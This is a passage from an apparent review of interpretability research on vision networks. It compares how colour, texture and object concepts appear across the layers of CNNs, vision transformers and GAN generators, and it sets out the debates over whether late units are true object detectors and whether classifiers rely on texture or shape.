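None of the classifiers compared across layers shows the reverse order, with objects early and simple patterns late. The depth at which object detectors become common is much less consistent. In AlexNet, objects are the largest group from the third of five layers, whereas in VGG-16 most object detectors appear only near the end. Filter size may explain much of this difference. VGG-16's filters are three pixels wide, and by the receptive field formula its units' receptive fields are 40 pixels wide in the seventh layer, 92 in the tenth and 196 in the thirteenth. AlexNet's are already 99 pixels wide in the third layer. If a unit must cover a certain amount of the image to detect most objects, the change to objects should come after about ten layers in VGG-16 and after three in AlexNet. A layer's number is therefore a poor guide to what units in the same-numbered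 layer of another architecture detect.

The share of parts varies even more. In AlexNet's conv5, object units outnumber part units seven to one, but in VGG-16's conv5_1 the numbers of object classes and parts are almost equal. It is impossible to tell how much of this difference comes from the networks, because the vocabulary includes 1,340 half-objects and the VGG-16 figures are counts of concepts instead of units. The two versions of ResNet50 are better evidence that the share of parts really can change, because Dreyer and colleagues labelled both the same way.

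It is also unclear how much colour and texture remain in the last layers of deep networks. *FaCT* (2025), a study of how classifiers use learned concepts, gives five examples each from an early and a late layer of DenseNet-121. The early examples include the legs of small animals as well as red dots, curves and tiles, and the late ones include red surfaces along with baby faces and ping-pong balls. Simple and complex concepts can therefore occur in both early and late layers, but five examples per layer are too few to show how common either is. According to *From Colors to Classes* (2025), Fel and colleagues found that simple features can also reach late layers through residual connections, which bypass the layers between.

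## Why the order arises, tested on untrained networks, transformers and generators

The convolutional classifiers described so far all detect simple patterns in early layers and objects in late ones, but they share several features that could each produce this order. Early units respond to only a small part of the image, late units come after more steps of computation, and training shapes the layers nearest the output most directly for the task. Untrained networks, vision transformers and image generators each lack at least one of these features, so they can help show which ones matter.

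### Three possible causes

One possible cause of the order is that early units receive input from only a small part of the image, such as an 11-pixel-wide patch in AlexNet's conv1. If this limit produces the order, a network whose first layer has access to the whole image could have object units in that layer.

Detecting complex concepts may also take several nonlinear steps. A single filter measures how well a patch matches one fixed pattern, but dogs differ in pose, size and colour, so a dog unit has to combine many of these measurements. If so, giving the first layer access to the whole image would make little difference to what it detects, and a network with only one or two layers would have few good object units, however much of the image they covered.

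The training task may also explain the order. A classifier must produce a class name, so units just before the output are useful if they distinguish classes, while earlier layers only have to pass on information that later layers can use. If the task is responsible, few units in late layers should detect objects when a network is untrained or was trained on a task where objects do not matter. In a network that generates pixels, units near the output should represent simple patterns.

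These causes can work together. The limited view and the need for several steps explain why objects are rare in early layers, but not why late units detect them. The training task explains the late layers better than the early ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute the order to the compositional structure of convolutional layers, which should give deeper layers more capacity for visually complex concepts. Their explanation covers both the view and the number of steps, which grow together as convolutional layers are stacked.

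### AlexNet before training

An AlexNet with random weights has the same receptive fields and the same number of nonlinear steps as a trained one. Bau and colleagues included such a network in their 2017 comparison of training tasks, which they repeated with more networks in the journal version. In both papers, they tested it only at conv5. They show its result in a bar chart but don't give the number in the text. They report there only that training on Places365 produced the most unique detectors, so the untrained network had fewer.

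Zhou and colleagues repeatedly dissected conv5 of the Places205 AlexNet during training. Object and part detectors began to appear at about 10,000 iterations of 256 images each, or 2.56 million images, slightly more than one pass through Places205. A few units were faster, including one that detected snowy mountains at iteration 2,446. Since the architecture stayed the same throughout, a large receptive field and several layers are not enough to produce object units without learned weights.

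The conv5 units did not become texture or material detectors first and object detectors later during training. Some did change what they detected, including two that detected roads before they detected cars and airplanes. The order across layers is therefore not simply a sequence that every unit goes through during training, with the late layers further along.

Neither paper reports results for conv1 to conv4 of the untrained network, so it is unknown whether random weights already produce a weak version of the order. They might do so in the first layer, where a random filter should respond strongly to a uniform patch of whichever colour suits its weights, and dissection could then give it a colour label. If so, learning would not be needed to explain some of the colour units in a trained conv1.

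### Other tasks for the same architecture

Zhou and colleagues also dissected networks trained with self-supervision, which takes its training signal from the images or videos themselves instead of human labels. The tasks included solving jigsaw puzzles of pictures, tracking things through a video and predicting the sounds that accompany a frame. All but one of these networks used AlexNet or a close variant, so their conv5 units had roughly the same receptive field and depth as a classifier's. These units included many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors.

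What each task requires may also explain why the networks learned different detectors. Networks trained to predict sounds or solve puzzles had some object and part detectors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that recognizing people and cars helps to predict sounds, while a puzzle requires matching the parts of an object. Recognizing textures may be enough for tracking or for colouring black-and-white pictures. A ResNet-18 trained to caption photographs, by contrast, had many object detectors in its last convolutional layer.

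These results are good evidence that the task affects what late units detect. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the networks were also trained on different collections of images and videos. The results cover only the last convolutional layer, so they do not show whether the early layers changed.

### Concepts in vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. It then passes the tokens through a series of blocks. In the first half of each block, called self-attention, each token takes in a weighted average of information from all the tokens. In the second half, a small network processes each token separately. A unit in the first block can therefore use information from the whole image, unlike a conv1 unit.

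In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski and colleagues tested whether the usual order also appears in vision transformers (ViTs). They studied four ViTs that were trained differently but shared an architecture of 12 blocks with 768 output units each. They labelled the units with CLIP-Dissect and its default word list, using 113,305 images from the ImageNet validation set and Broden.

In every block, they kept only the units whose label had an above-average similarity score for that block. This left an average of 309 to 331 units per block, depending on the model, or just over 40%. The remaining labels were made up of 1,450 different words, which they sorted into categories with the help of two chatbots and then checked by hand.

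Colours were the largest category at the start of all four models, but they declined steadily and had almost disappeared by the last block. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle blocks and declined later without vanishing. Objects and machines, and natural elements and organisms, were a small part of the early blocks but dominated the late ones.

The number of different concepts also grew, from fewer than 100 in the early blocks to about twice as many in the late ones. Many units in the early blocks had the same label. For example, 19 units in the first block of the ViT trained with class labels had the label "green". In the late blocks, a label usually occurred only once or twice.

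The models departed from this pattern in ways that often fit their training:

| Model | Training | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| supervised ViT | predict the class labels of ImageNet-21k | most distinct concepts; many organisms in late blocks |
| CLIP | match images with their captions | about 25% of units in late blocks label activities |
| MAE | reconstruct hidden parts of images | almost half the units in middle blocks label textures and materials; fewest distinct concepts |
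| DINOv2 | learn from 142 million images without labels | places and activities peak in middle blocks; number of concepts dips early and jumps in the last block |

Of the four models, MAE comes closest to testing whether the training task explains the order, because filling in hidden pixels depends heavily on texture. It still had colours first and more objects later. DINOv2 learned without class labels or captions, yet it had a very high share of organisms in its late blocks and a steep rise in objects in the last one. Late units can therefore match objects without human labels, and any explanation based on the training task has to allow for other tasks that make objects useful.

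### Checks on the transformer result

The cut-off makes the blocks comparable in size, but a block whose labels are mostly poor still contributes about 40% of its units. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that this hides any real difference in interpretability between layers and models. The average cut-off was about 0.17 for three of the models, close to the 0.16 that Oikarinen and Weng had recommended after a user study. It was 0.21 for DINOv2, so a fixed cut-off would have left that model with more units and concepts. Dorszewski and colleagues report that the results for the categories stay the same with a fixed cut-off.

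They also describe their categories as subjective. Each word belongs to exactly one, even if it would fit several. As with Broden, the vocabulary may account for part of the increase in distinct concepts, since only 119 of the 1,450 words are colours, textures or materials, while 703 are objects or organisms.

For a second measurement, which did not use word labels, Dorszewski and colleagues took the five images that most activated each unit and estimated their visual complexity with a network trained on human ratings of 9,600 images. Average complexity rose from block to block in three of the models. In DINOv2 it peaked in the middle blocks, fell a little and rose again in the last. These results support the general direction of the change, which matters because CLIP-based labels were hardly better than random ones in the lower half of a ResNet. They do not confirm that "green" or "dotted"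 correctly describes any particular unit.

### ResNet50 and retrained transformers

The same procedure, applied to the last convolutional layer of each of five stages of a ResNet50, produced a very similar profile. Colours were most important at the start, textures and materials in the middle, and objects and other complex concepts at the end. After the cut-off, the five layers had 32, 92, 209, 423 and 893 labelled units.

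The two architectures differed most in the middle layers, where ResNet50 had more texture units and the average ViT had more units for objects and natural elements. The earlier appearance of object units in ViTs fits the limited view explanation, since ViTs have early access to the whole image. However, the difference could also come from the training data, because ResNet50 learned from the ordinary version of ImageNet, while three of the four ViTs (all except MAE) learned from other, much larger collections.

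Dorszewski and colleagues then retrained three of the ViTs on two new tasks, distinguishing 200 species of birds and distinguishing eight types of blood cell under a microscope. For blood cells, where colour and shape matter most, the share of units detecting colours and textures rose, and the shares detecting objects, organisms and activities fell. For birds, the share detecting colours also rose, but the share detecting organisms rose only slightly. Retraining generally reduced the number of different concepts in the late blocks. Each model kept its architecture and started from its previously learned weights, so these changes must come from the new tasks and their images.

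### How much of the image early blocks use

The comparison with transformers is a strong test of the limited view explanation only if early blocks use distant parts of the image. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured this in ViTs of several sizes, most of them trained on JFT-300M, a set of 300 million images. Self-attention has several parallel heads, each with its own weights for combining tokens. For each head, the researchers averaged the distance between a patch and the patches it draws on over 5,000 images, weighting each distance by how much that patch contributes.

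In the lowest layers, some heads drew mostly on nearby patches and others on the whole image, while in the highest layers all heads were global. The local heads depended on enough training data. When Raghu and colleagues trained the two largest ViTs only on ImageNet, the early layers did not learn to attend locally, and these models were much less accurate. So large transformers can learn to attend locally in their early layers, a restriction built into convolutional networks, and they seem to benefit from it.

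To find out whether global heads also compute something different, Raghu and colleagues compared them with the lower layers of a ResNet. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of activations by asking which images each of them treats as alike. For each set, it starts from a table with the similarity of every pair of images, adjusted so that the rows and columns average zero. If $K'$ and $L'$ are the two tables, then

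$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K'_{ij} L'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K'^2_{ij}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L'^2_{ij}}}$$

The score is 1 if one table is a scaled copy of the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The most local heads in the first block were most similar to the early ResNet layers, and the similarity fell steadily as the heads became more global. So the first block of a ViT contains information that early convolutional layers lack. However, CKA doesn't show what the features are, so the global heads could be computing either the overall colour of a picture or something about objects.

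Raghu and colleagues also measured which pixels most influence a position in each layer. These pixels covered a larger region in the early layers of a ViT than in those of a ResNet, and the region became much more global about halfway through the ViT. The patch at the position itself kept a strong influence because residual connections carry each token past the processing in every block. A first-block unit can therefore use the whole image but may still depend mainly on one patch. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) annotated about 6,600 features from three ViTs and likewise found that the early layers mostly detected patterns within single patches.

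The transformer results show that the order is not caused only by a fixed limit on how much of the image a unit can see, but a learned preference for nearby patches could have a similar effect. The large ViTs trained only on ImageNet would be a better test, because their early heads are not local. If their first blocks also had mostly colour units, locality would be very unlikely to be the reason. Raghu and colleagues did not label the units of these models, and Dorszewski and colleagues studied different models.

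### Further evidence from transformers

More recent studies find much the same order with other methods. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) matched each layer of a 12-layer CLIP model with descriptive words on eight datasets. Colours and textures usually peaked in layers 2 to 5, and objects and activities in layers 9 to 12. *VisualScratchpad* (2026), which used sparse autoencoders on a 24-layer CLIP model, describes colours and simple textures in the early layers, objects in the middle and whole scenes in the deeper ones. The annotated features from 2025 also went from colours and lines to objects, but many in the middle layers, such as the narrow space between two things or the vanishing point of a picture, were hard to name. A word list would probably miss these or mislabel them.

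*Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) passed the output of each layer of a ViT to the language model normally attached to its last layer and examined the resulting words. Words for attributes such as colour became more common from layer 5 and peaked around layer 15. Object recognition stayed at or below chance until about layer 12. Part of this delay may come from the method, because the connection to the language model had learned to process only the last layer's output. The paper defends the method by arguing that residual connections carry the output of every earlier layer into the last one.

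*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) provides evidence that several steps are needed. It tested whether a simple classifier could tell from a layer's activations which side of an edge belongs to the object in front. On natural photographs, the classifier's accuracy rose over the first few layers and peaked around the middle ones. On artificial images that isolate a particular shape cue, its accuracy was about chance in the early layers. In photographs, those layers had apparently supplied only features that tend to accompany foreground objects. Access to the whole image from the first block was therefore not enough for a reliable answer in the early layers, although this too could be because early attention is partly local.

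The training task seems to affect how much low-level information the late layers keep. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) labelled images by low-level properties, such as warm colours or smooth texture, and checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in each layer shared its property. In the early layers of all the models, more than 48% of them did. In the late layers, this share fell considerably for two models trained to classify, a ViT and a ConvNeXt, which is a modern convolutional network. It stayed high in DINOv2 and in iGPT, a transformer trained to predict pixels. The two classifiers lost low-level information in a similar way despite their different architectures, which suggests that the task explains the loss.

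This result for DINOv2 can hold even though Dorszewski and colleagues labelled many late units as organisms and objects. They labelled single units, while the DINOv2 result comes from distances computed from a whole layer. A layer can have specialized units for animals and still place two pictures of green grass close together.

### Image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the code, into an image. The other network learns to distinguish these images from photographs, while the generator learns to produce images that the other network classifies as photographs. The generator runs in the opposite direction to a classifier, since it outputs pixels instead of taking them as input.

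In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues adapted dissection to such generators. They used a segmentation network to outline the objects in each finished image, then compared these outlines with the regions where a unit was active while the generator produced the image. A unit labelled "sofa" is active before the sofa exists and may help to produce it, so the label does not mean that the unit detects sofas.

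Dissecting all 14 internal convolutional layers of a generator for pictures of living rooms showed that almost no unit in the first layer matched an object, apart from two that tended to be active where the ceiling would be. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and parts, and the variety of object concepts peaked in layers 4 to 6. In layer 4 alone, 65 of the 512 units matched sofas. From layer 10 on, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

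Human annotators agreed on a description for 201 of the 512 units in layer 4. Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of these, and raters accepted 149 of those labels. The evidence for the last layers is less exact. The vocabulary that Bau and colleagues list for this study includes objects, parts and materials, but no colours or edges, so the description of those layers probably relies partly on looking at the units' images.

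In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues dissected a generator of kitchens with 15 convolutional layers. The number of different object and part concepts peaked in layer 5, which had 19 object units, 41 part units, one material unit and six colour units. Bau and colleagues also note that several units often match the same concept, so these may be counts of concepts rather than units. The peak is in the middle of the generator, whereas in the study's VGG-16 classifier it is at the end. Bau and colleagues do not state the mix of types in the layers near the output, so the evidence that materials, edges and colours dominate there comes from the living-room generator.

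The design of the generator may exaggerate this profile. In the kitchen generator, the first layer has a 4×4 activation map, so each position covers 64×64 pixels of the final image. A unit with such a coarse map could hardly match the outline of a chair, even if it determined where the chair would be. The number of units per layer is 512 up to layer 6, then falls to 32 by layer 14. A layer with 32 units can match at most 32 different objects, so some decline after the middle would occur even if the share of object units stayed the same. The falling number of units would not explain why the remaining ones match materials and colours.

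Layers near the output also still carry information about objects, even though they lack object units. Bau and colleagues point out in *GAN Dissection* that every layer must contain all the information needed to produce the image, so the question is how each layer encodes it. They switched on 20 door units in layer 4 and measured how the later layers changed. The effect grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12, well after the layers with the most object units. It was larger on buildings than near trees or sky, where the generator would not normally put a door.

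### How far the tests separate the causes

The training task is the best-supported explanation for what late layers detect. Object detectors in AlexNet's conv5 appear only with training, and networks with the same architecture trained on other tasks have far fewer of them. A ViT retrained on blood cells detects more colours and textures and fewer objects. Generators also fit this explanation. Their last layers come after the most nonlinear steps but have few object units, so more steps may make object units possible but don't ensure that they persist in later layers.

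Generators are less useful for separating the effect of the task from the effect of the size of the region each unit covers. Every unit in a generator depends on the whole code, so a limited view of the input cannot explain the order there. But a unit near the output can change only a small patch of the image, and a patch a few pixels wide is as unlikely to contain a sofa in a generated image as in a photograph. This limit and the need to produce exact pixels both predict simple patterns in the last layers.

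Early features seem to depend less on the details of training. Colours came first in all four ViTs, although one had learned from class labels, one from captions, one from hidden patches and one from unlabelled images. Raghu and colleagues also found that a ViT's lower layers were very similar whether it had learned from 3% of the training images or all of them, whereas the higher layers needed much more data.

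It remains unclear whether early layers detect simple concepts because their units see only a small part of the image or because too few processing steps come before them. In AlexNet's conv1, the small view alone would be enough to prevent units from detecting almost all objects. ViTs have no such fixed limit, yet simple concepts still appear before complex ones, which makes the number of steps more likely as a general cause. Dorszewski and colleagues also suggest that complex concepts might need the nonlinear steps that come with depth. But their experiments do not vary the number of blocks, and attention in early blocks is still partly local.

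Depth is also hard to separate from closeness to the output, since each successive layer of a classifier is both further from the input and closer to the class labels. Transformers of different depths, trained on the same task, could distinguish the two. If objects always appeared after about six blocks, rather than about three quarters of the way through, the number of steps would be a better explanation than the training task. Objects peak in layers 9 to 12 of the 12-layer CLIP model, and *VisualScratchpad* chose layer 18 of the 24-layer one for its strong match with objects. These positions are similar as a share of total depth, which weakly favours the task, but the two studies used different methods, and the larger model was examined at only six layers.

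## Whether late units detect objects, and what happens to colour and texture

In every classifier compared so far, late layers have more units with object labels than early layers do. But a unit can get the label "dog" even if its strongest activations match dogs poorly. It may also respond to a feature of dogs, such as fur or a snout, rather than to the whole animal. A unit with an object label may still carry information about colour and texture, which the layer profile would not show.

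### What an IoU of 0.04 means

Suppose a unit's active region covers 10,000 pixels across a set of pictures, the dogs in them cover 15,000, and the two areas overlap by 1,000. The combined area is 24,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.042, so the unit passes the usual cut-off and counts as a dog detector. Yet 90% of its active region lies outside the dogs, and it misses 93% of their area.

Let $a$ be the share of the active region that lies on the object, and $b$ the share of the object's area that the active region covers. The definition of IoU then gives

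$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} - 1$$

The same IoU can therefore come from a unit whose activations rarely fall outside the object but cover little of it, or from one whose activations cover the whole object and much else. The table shows both cases for several IoU scores. The last score is the highest among the examples on the Network Dissection project page.

| IoU | $a$ and $b$, if they are equal | $b$, if half the active region lies on the object |
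|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 8% | 4% |
| 0.09 | 17% | 10% |
| 0.15 | 26% | 18% |
| 0.293 | 45% | 41% |

Even a low score is well above chance. If dogs and the active region each cover 0.5% of the pixels, a randomly placed region would have an IoU of about 0.0025, a sixteenth of the cut-off. Scores are low partly because dissection uses only the strongest activations and a coarse map that cannot follow a dog's outline. A unit that responded to every dog's face and nothing else would have a low IoU even though it never missed a dog, because its active region would cover only a small part of each animal. Testing whether a unit distinguishes pictures with dogs from pictures without them requires counting pictures instead of pixels.

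### Hits and false alarms

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, did this for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They ran all of its roughly 1.3 million images through the network, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of 233 units in conv5 and about 5,000 in the two fully connected layers that follow, fc6 and fc7. They then compared several measures of how selective each unit is for one of the 1,000 classes:

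- Precision is the share of the 60 most activating images that belong to the class. It approximates the measure of the same name in the 2014 study by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues.
- Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) is $(\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A})/(\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A})$, where $\mu_A$ is the unit's mean activation for images of the class and $\mu_{\neg A}$ its mean for all others.
- Recall at perfect precision is the share of the class's images that activate the unit more than any image of another class does.
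- Maximum informedness is the highest value of recall plus specificity minus 1 at any threshold. Recall is the share of the class's images above the threshold, and specificity is the share of all other images below it.

The measures disagreed widely. In fc7, 1,487 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit in the three layers completely separated one class from all the others, and the highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08. The unit with this recall was a Monarch butterfly unit with a precision of 0.97, but at least one picture of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch pictures did.

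Of the 60 images that most activated another Monarch unit, in fc6, 59 showed Monarchs, a precision of 0.98. However, those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images the network had classified correctly, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold includes more Monarchs but also many other images. Gale and colleagues report that at the threshold with the highest informedness (0.82), over 99% of the images above it did not show Monarchs. They conclude that such units respond to unknown features that are somewhat more common in one class than in others, and that the hidden layers contain no object detectors.

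The figure of 99% sounds worse than it is, because Monarchs make up only one in 580 of the images. If half of the images had shown Monarchs, at most 15% of those above the same threshold would have been false alarms. (For a third Monarch unit, with an informedness of 0.91, the paper also gives a share above 99%, although its other figures allow at most about 98%.)

In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues, who invented dissection, tested a unit using balanced accuracy, a measure that does not depend on how rare the object is. The unit was in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365, and dissection had labelled it "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. None of the network's training labels named airplanes, although classes such as "runway" and "hangar" often contain them. The test used pictures from ImageNet, which the network had never seen, and checked whether the unit's highest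 activation in each picture exceeded a fixed threshold. This separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so it equals half of informedness plus one half. This makes the two studies comparable:

| Unit | Informedness | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| airplane, VGG-16 (Bau and colleagues) | 0.71 | 85.6% |
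| Monarch, AlexNet fc6 (Gale and colleagues) | 0.82 | 91% |
| Monarch, AlexNet (Gale and colleagues) | 0.91 | 95.5% |

By this measure, the butterfly units that Gale and colleagues reject as detectors did better than the airplane unit that Bau and colleagues present as one. The comparison is a little unfair to the airplane unit, because the AlexNet had learned "Monarch" as a class and the VGG-16 had no airplane label. Most of the airplane unit's detections in a large mixed collection would also be false alarms. If it correctly classifies 85.6% of airplanes and 85.6% of everything else, then among 100,000 ImageNet pictures with 200 airplanes, about 171 airplanes and 14,400 other pictures would exceed the threshold. The two groups mainly disagree about how well a unit must perform to be called a "detector", which Gale and colleagues call a question of terminology. Both studies' results are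 consistent with units that provide useful evidence for an object but could not identify it alone.

Gale and colleagues also looked at 49 units in larger networks that dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They used 100,000 ImageNet images, of which 300 showed buses, and counted the buses among the 100 images that activated each unit most. Six of the units show the range:

| Network and training set | IoU for "bus" | Buses in the top 100 | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other images |
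|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Places365 | 0.15 | 53 | 157.6 | 15.2 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 0.04 | 8 | 54.0 | 5.9 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 0.17 | 27 | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 0.13 | 6 | 34.8 | 11.4 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0 | 72.5 | 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.08 | 58 | 125.7 | 22.0 |

All 49 units were more active on buses than on other images on average, but none had more than 58 buses in its top 100 images. Random choice would give 0.3, so 58 is a strong association. In VGG-16, units with a higher IoU generally had more buses among their top images. In GoogLeNet, IoU predicted this number poorly, and one unit with an IoU of 0.11 had no buses in its top images. Differences between the image collections may be partly responsible, because dissection found these units with Broden's pictures, and a unit that picks out buses in a street might respond more to something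 else among ImageNet's thousand classes.

The AlexNet results may also underestimate how well units detect broad categories. ImageNet divides dogs into more than a hundred breeds, and Gale and colleagues scored each AlexNet unit on its best single class. A unit that responded equally to all dogs would have very low precision for any one breed. The bus test avoids this problem by counting the three bus classes together.

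### The philosophical objection

*Network Dissection* labels units by where they are active. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that for part of a network to represent a concept, it must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it must also remove or change the concept's effect on the prediction. A unit that is active on dogs but makes no difference to how the network classifies dogs would fail the second condition. Researchers need to switch units off to test that condition, because they cannot determine it from the labels alone.

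Freiesleben also considers the evidence for the first condition weak. He points out that the best example units reach an IoU of only about 30%, that the cut-off of 0.04 has no stated justification, and that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit in a ResNet. Up to 37 units in that network share the label "airplane", which he finds hard to reconcile with the idea that a concept is stored in a single unit.

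The objection to the cut-off is valid, but an IoU of 0.3 is better than it seems. It corresponds to 46% of the active region lying on the object and covering 46% of the object. Even the segmentation network from the 2020 study, which had learned to outline objects, had an average IoU of only 23.4%. That average comes from different pictures and includes many rare objects, but it suggests that a coarse unit not trained on outlines could hardly score much above 0.3. The 37 airplane units are a stronger argument. If several dozen units each respond to some airplanes, the label "airplane" correctly describes what they have in common, but the network's ability to recognize airplanes depends on the group.

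### Fur, snouts and whole dogs

A unit can be reliably more active on dogs without responding to the shape of a dog. Fur, eyes and the outline of the body all lie within the area that an annotator marks as "dog", so a unit that detects any of them could be labelled "dog". A fur unit might have a higher IoU than a snout unit, because fur covers more of the animal.

Many descriptions of convolutional networks assume that late units respond to the shapes of objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. They made 1,280 such images from 16 categories using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One showed a cat with the skin of an elephant, and a ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence.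 People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The table gives the shares of decisions that matched the shape and the texture, leaving out answers that matched neither.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The preference for texture depends on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues made a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer helped to identify the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape in 81% of its decisions. Its architecture was unchanged, so convolution does not prevent a network from using shape.

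Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed that a classifier hardly needs large shapes to do well on ImageNet. They replaced most of the 3×3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1×1 filters, so that even the units of the last convolutional layer had a receptive field only 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. The resulting network, BagNet, calculates the evidence for each class from each patch separately and averages it over the image, so the arrangement of the patches doesn't affect the result. With 33-pixel patches, the correct class was among its five highest-ranked answers for 87.6% of the images. With 17-pixel patches, it was for 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet.

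The patches that gave the most evidence for a class often showed small parts of the object or things that happened to appear with it. BagNets recognized flamingos by their beaks. They recognized the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers often hold up their catch in photos. A unit that responded to such fingers could look like a fish detector if one checked only whether it was active on pictures of tench. Dissection is less prone to this mistake because it compares the unit's active region with the outline of the fish.

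BagNet also slightly strengthens the case that early units detect simple patterns because few computational steps come before them. After many layers of processing, a 17-pixel patch provides evidence about classes, even though it is closer in size to what AlexNet's conv1 covers (11 pixels) than to what conv2 covers (51). A small patch can therefore contain patterns that are specific to one kind of object.

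Ordinary networks might still use more of the image than BagNets do. Brendel and Bethge tested this by rearranging photographs in a way that keeps local patterns but destroys the overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of these pictures hard to recognize. In another test, they covered patches of a photograph one at a time and then all at once. For a BagNet, the effects of covering single patches add up to the effect of covering them together if the patches are far enough apart. VGG-16 behaved much the same for patches more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper networks combined distant parts of the image more.

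### The challenge of 2025

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that style transfer copies the second object's colours and pieces of its outline along with its texture. The transferred pattern also filled the background, so it covered more area than the shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. Burgert and colleagues also argue that a forced choice shows which of two conflicting cues has more influence, but that a network may still depend heavily on the other cue in normal photographs.

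Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images. They used 800 ImageNet photographs in the same 16 categories. For comparison, twenty people also took the test, choosing from a list of words instead of icons. The researchers cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

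| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| ViT from CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, and that the older experiment made this look like a preference for texture. Modern training considerably reduced this dependence in ResNet-50, but EfficientNet, another convolutional network, still depended on local shape.

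The comparison between 80% and 28% is not clear-cut, because shuffling removed more of the shape than smoothing removed of the texture. Burgert and colleagues measured what remained on a scale where the original image scores 1. Smoothing left a texture score of 0.52, while shuffling the 6×6 grid left a shape score of 0.18. A stronger texture filter would probably have lowered accuracy further, but it would also have damaged the edges. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

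Their results also agree with BagNet's better than the two titles suggest. In a 224-pixel image, each piece of the 6×6 grid is about 37 pixels wide. Only about 3% of the 33-pixel squares in the original image lie entirely within one piece, so shuffling breaks up nearly every patch that a BagNet with 33-pixel patches would use. With the 3×3 grid, whose pieces are 75 pixels wide, about 44% of these squares stay intact, and the ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy. Both studies are consistent with a network that gets much of its evidence from patterns a few tens of pixels wide, such as an eye or the edge of an ear.

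Whether such a pattern counts as texture or local shape depends partly on the definition. Geirhos and colleagues define texture by statistics that stay the same across a region, so a picture filled with bottles is a bottle texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, so the outline of a bottle counts as shape wherever it appears.

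The two accounts predict different behaviour from a unit labelled "dog". If the unit responds to fur, it should stay active on a cat with a dog's coat and become much less active when a filter smooths the coat away. If it responds to local shape, smoothing should have little effect, but cutting the face into small pieces should sharply reduce its activation. Only a unit for the whole animal should depend on how the head, body and legs are arranged. The experiments above measure the answers of complete networks, so they do not show what any particular unit responds to. But in an older ImageNet classifier, which loses little accuracy when large pieces of the image change places, most "dog" units probably respond to something smaller than a dog. One confirmed case is the fur unit in InceptionV1, whose optimized image first looked like a dog's head.

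What late units detect may also depend on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on medical and satellite images and found that the medical networks depended more on colour and the satellite networks more on texture. Fields and residential areas have typical surface patterns but no fixed outline, so late units in a satellite network could respond to texture and still detect what the network was trained to recognize.

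### Colour and texture in the later layers

Few units in AlexNet's conv5 have colour or texture labels, but each unit has only one label. If a unit responds more to red mushrooms than to brown ones and its label is "mushroom", the label doesn't record the unit's sensitivity to colour. Measurements on whole layers avoid this problem.

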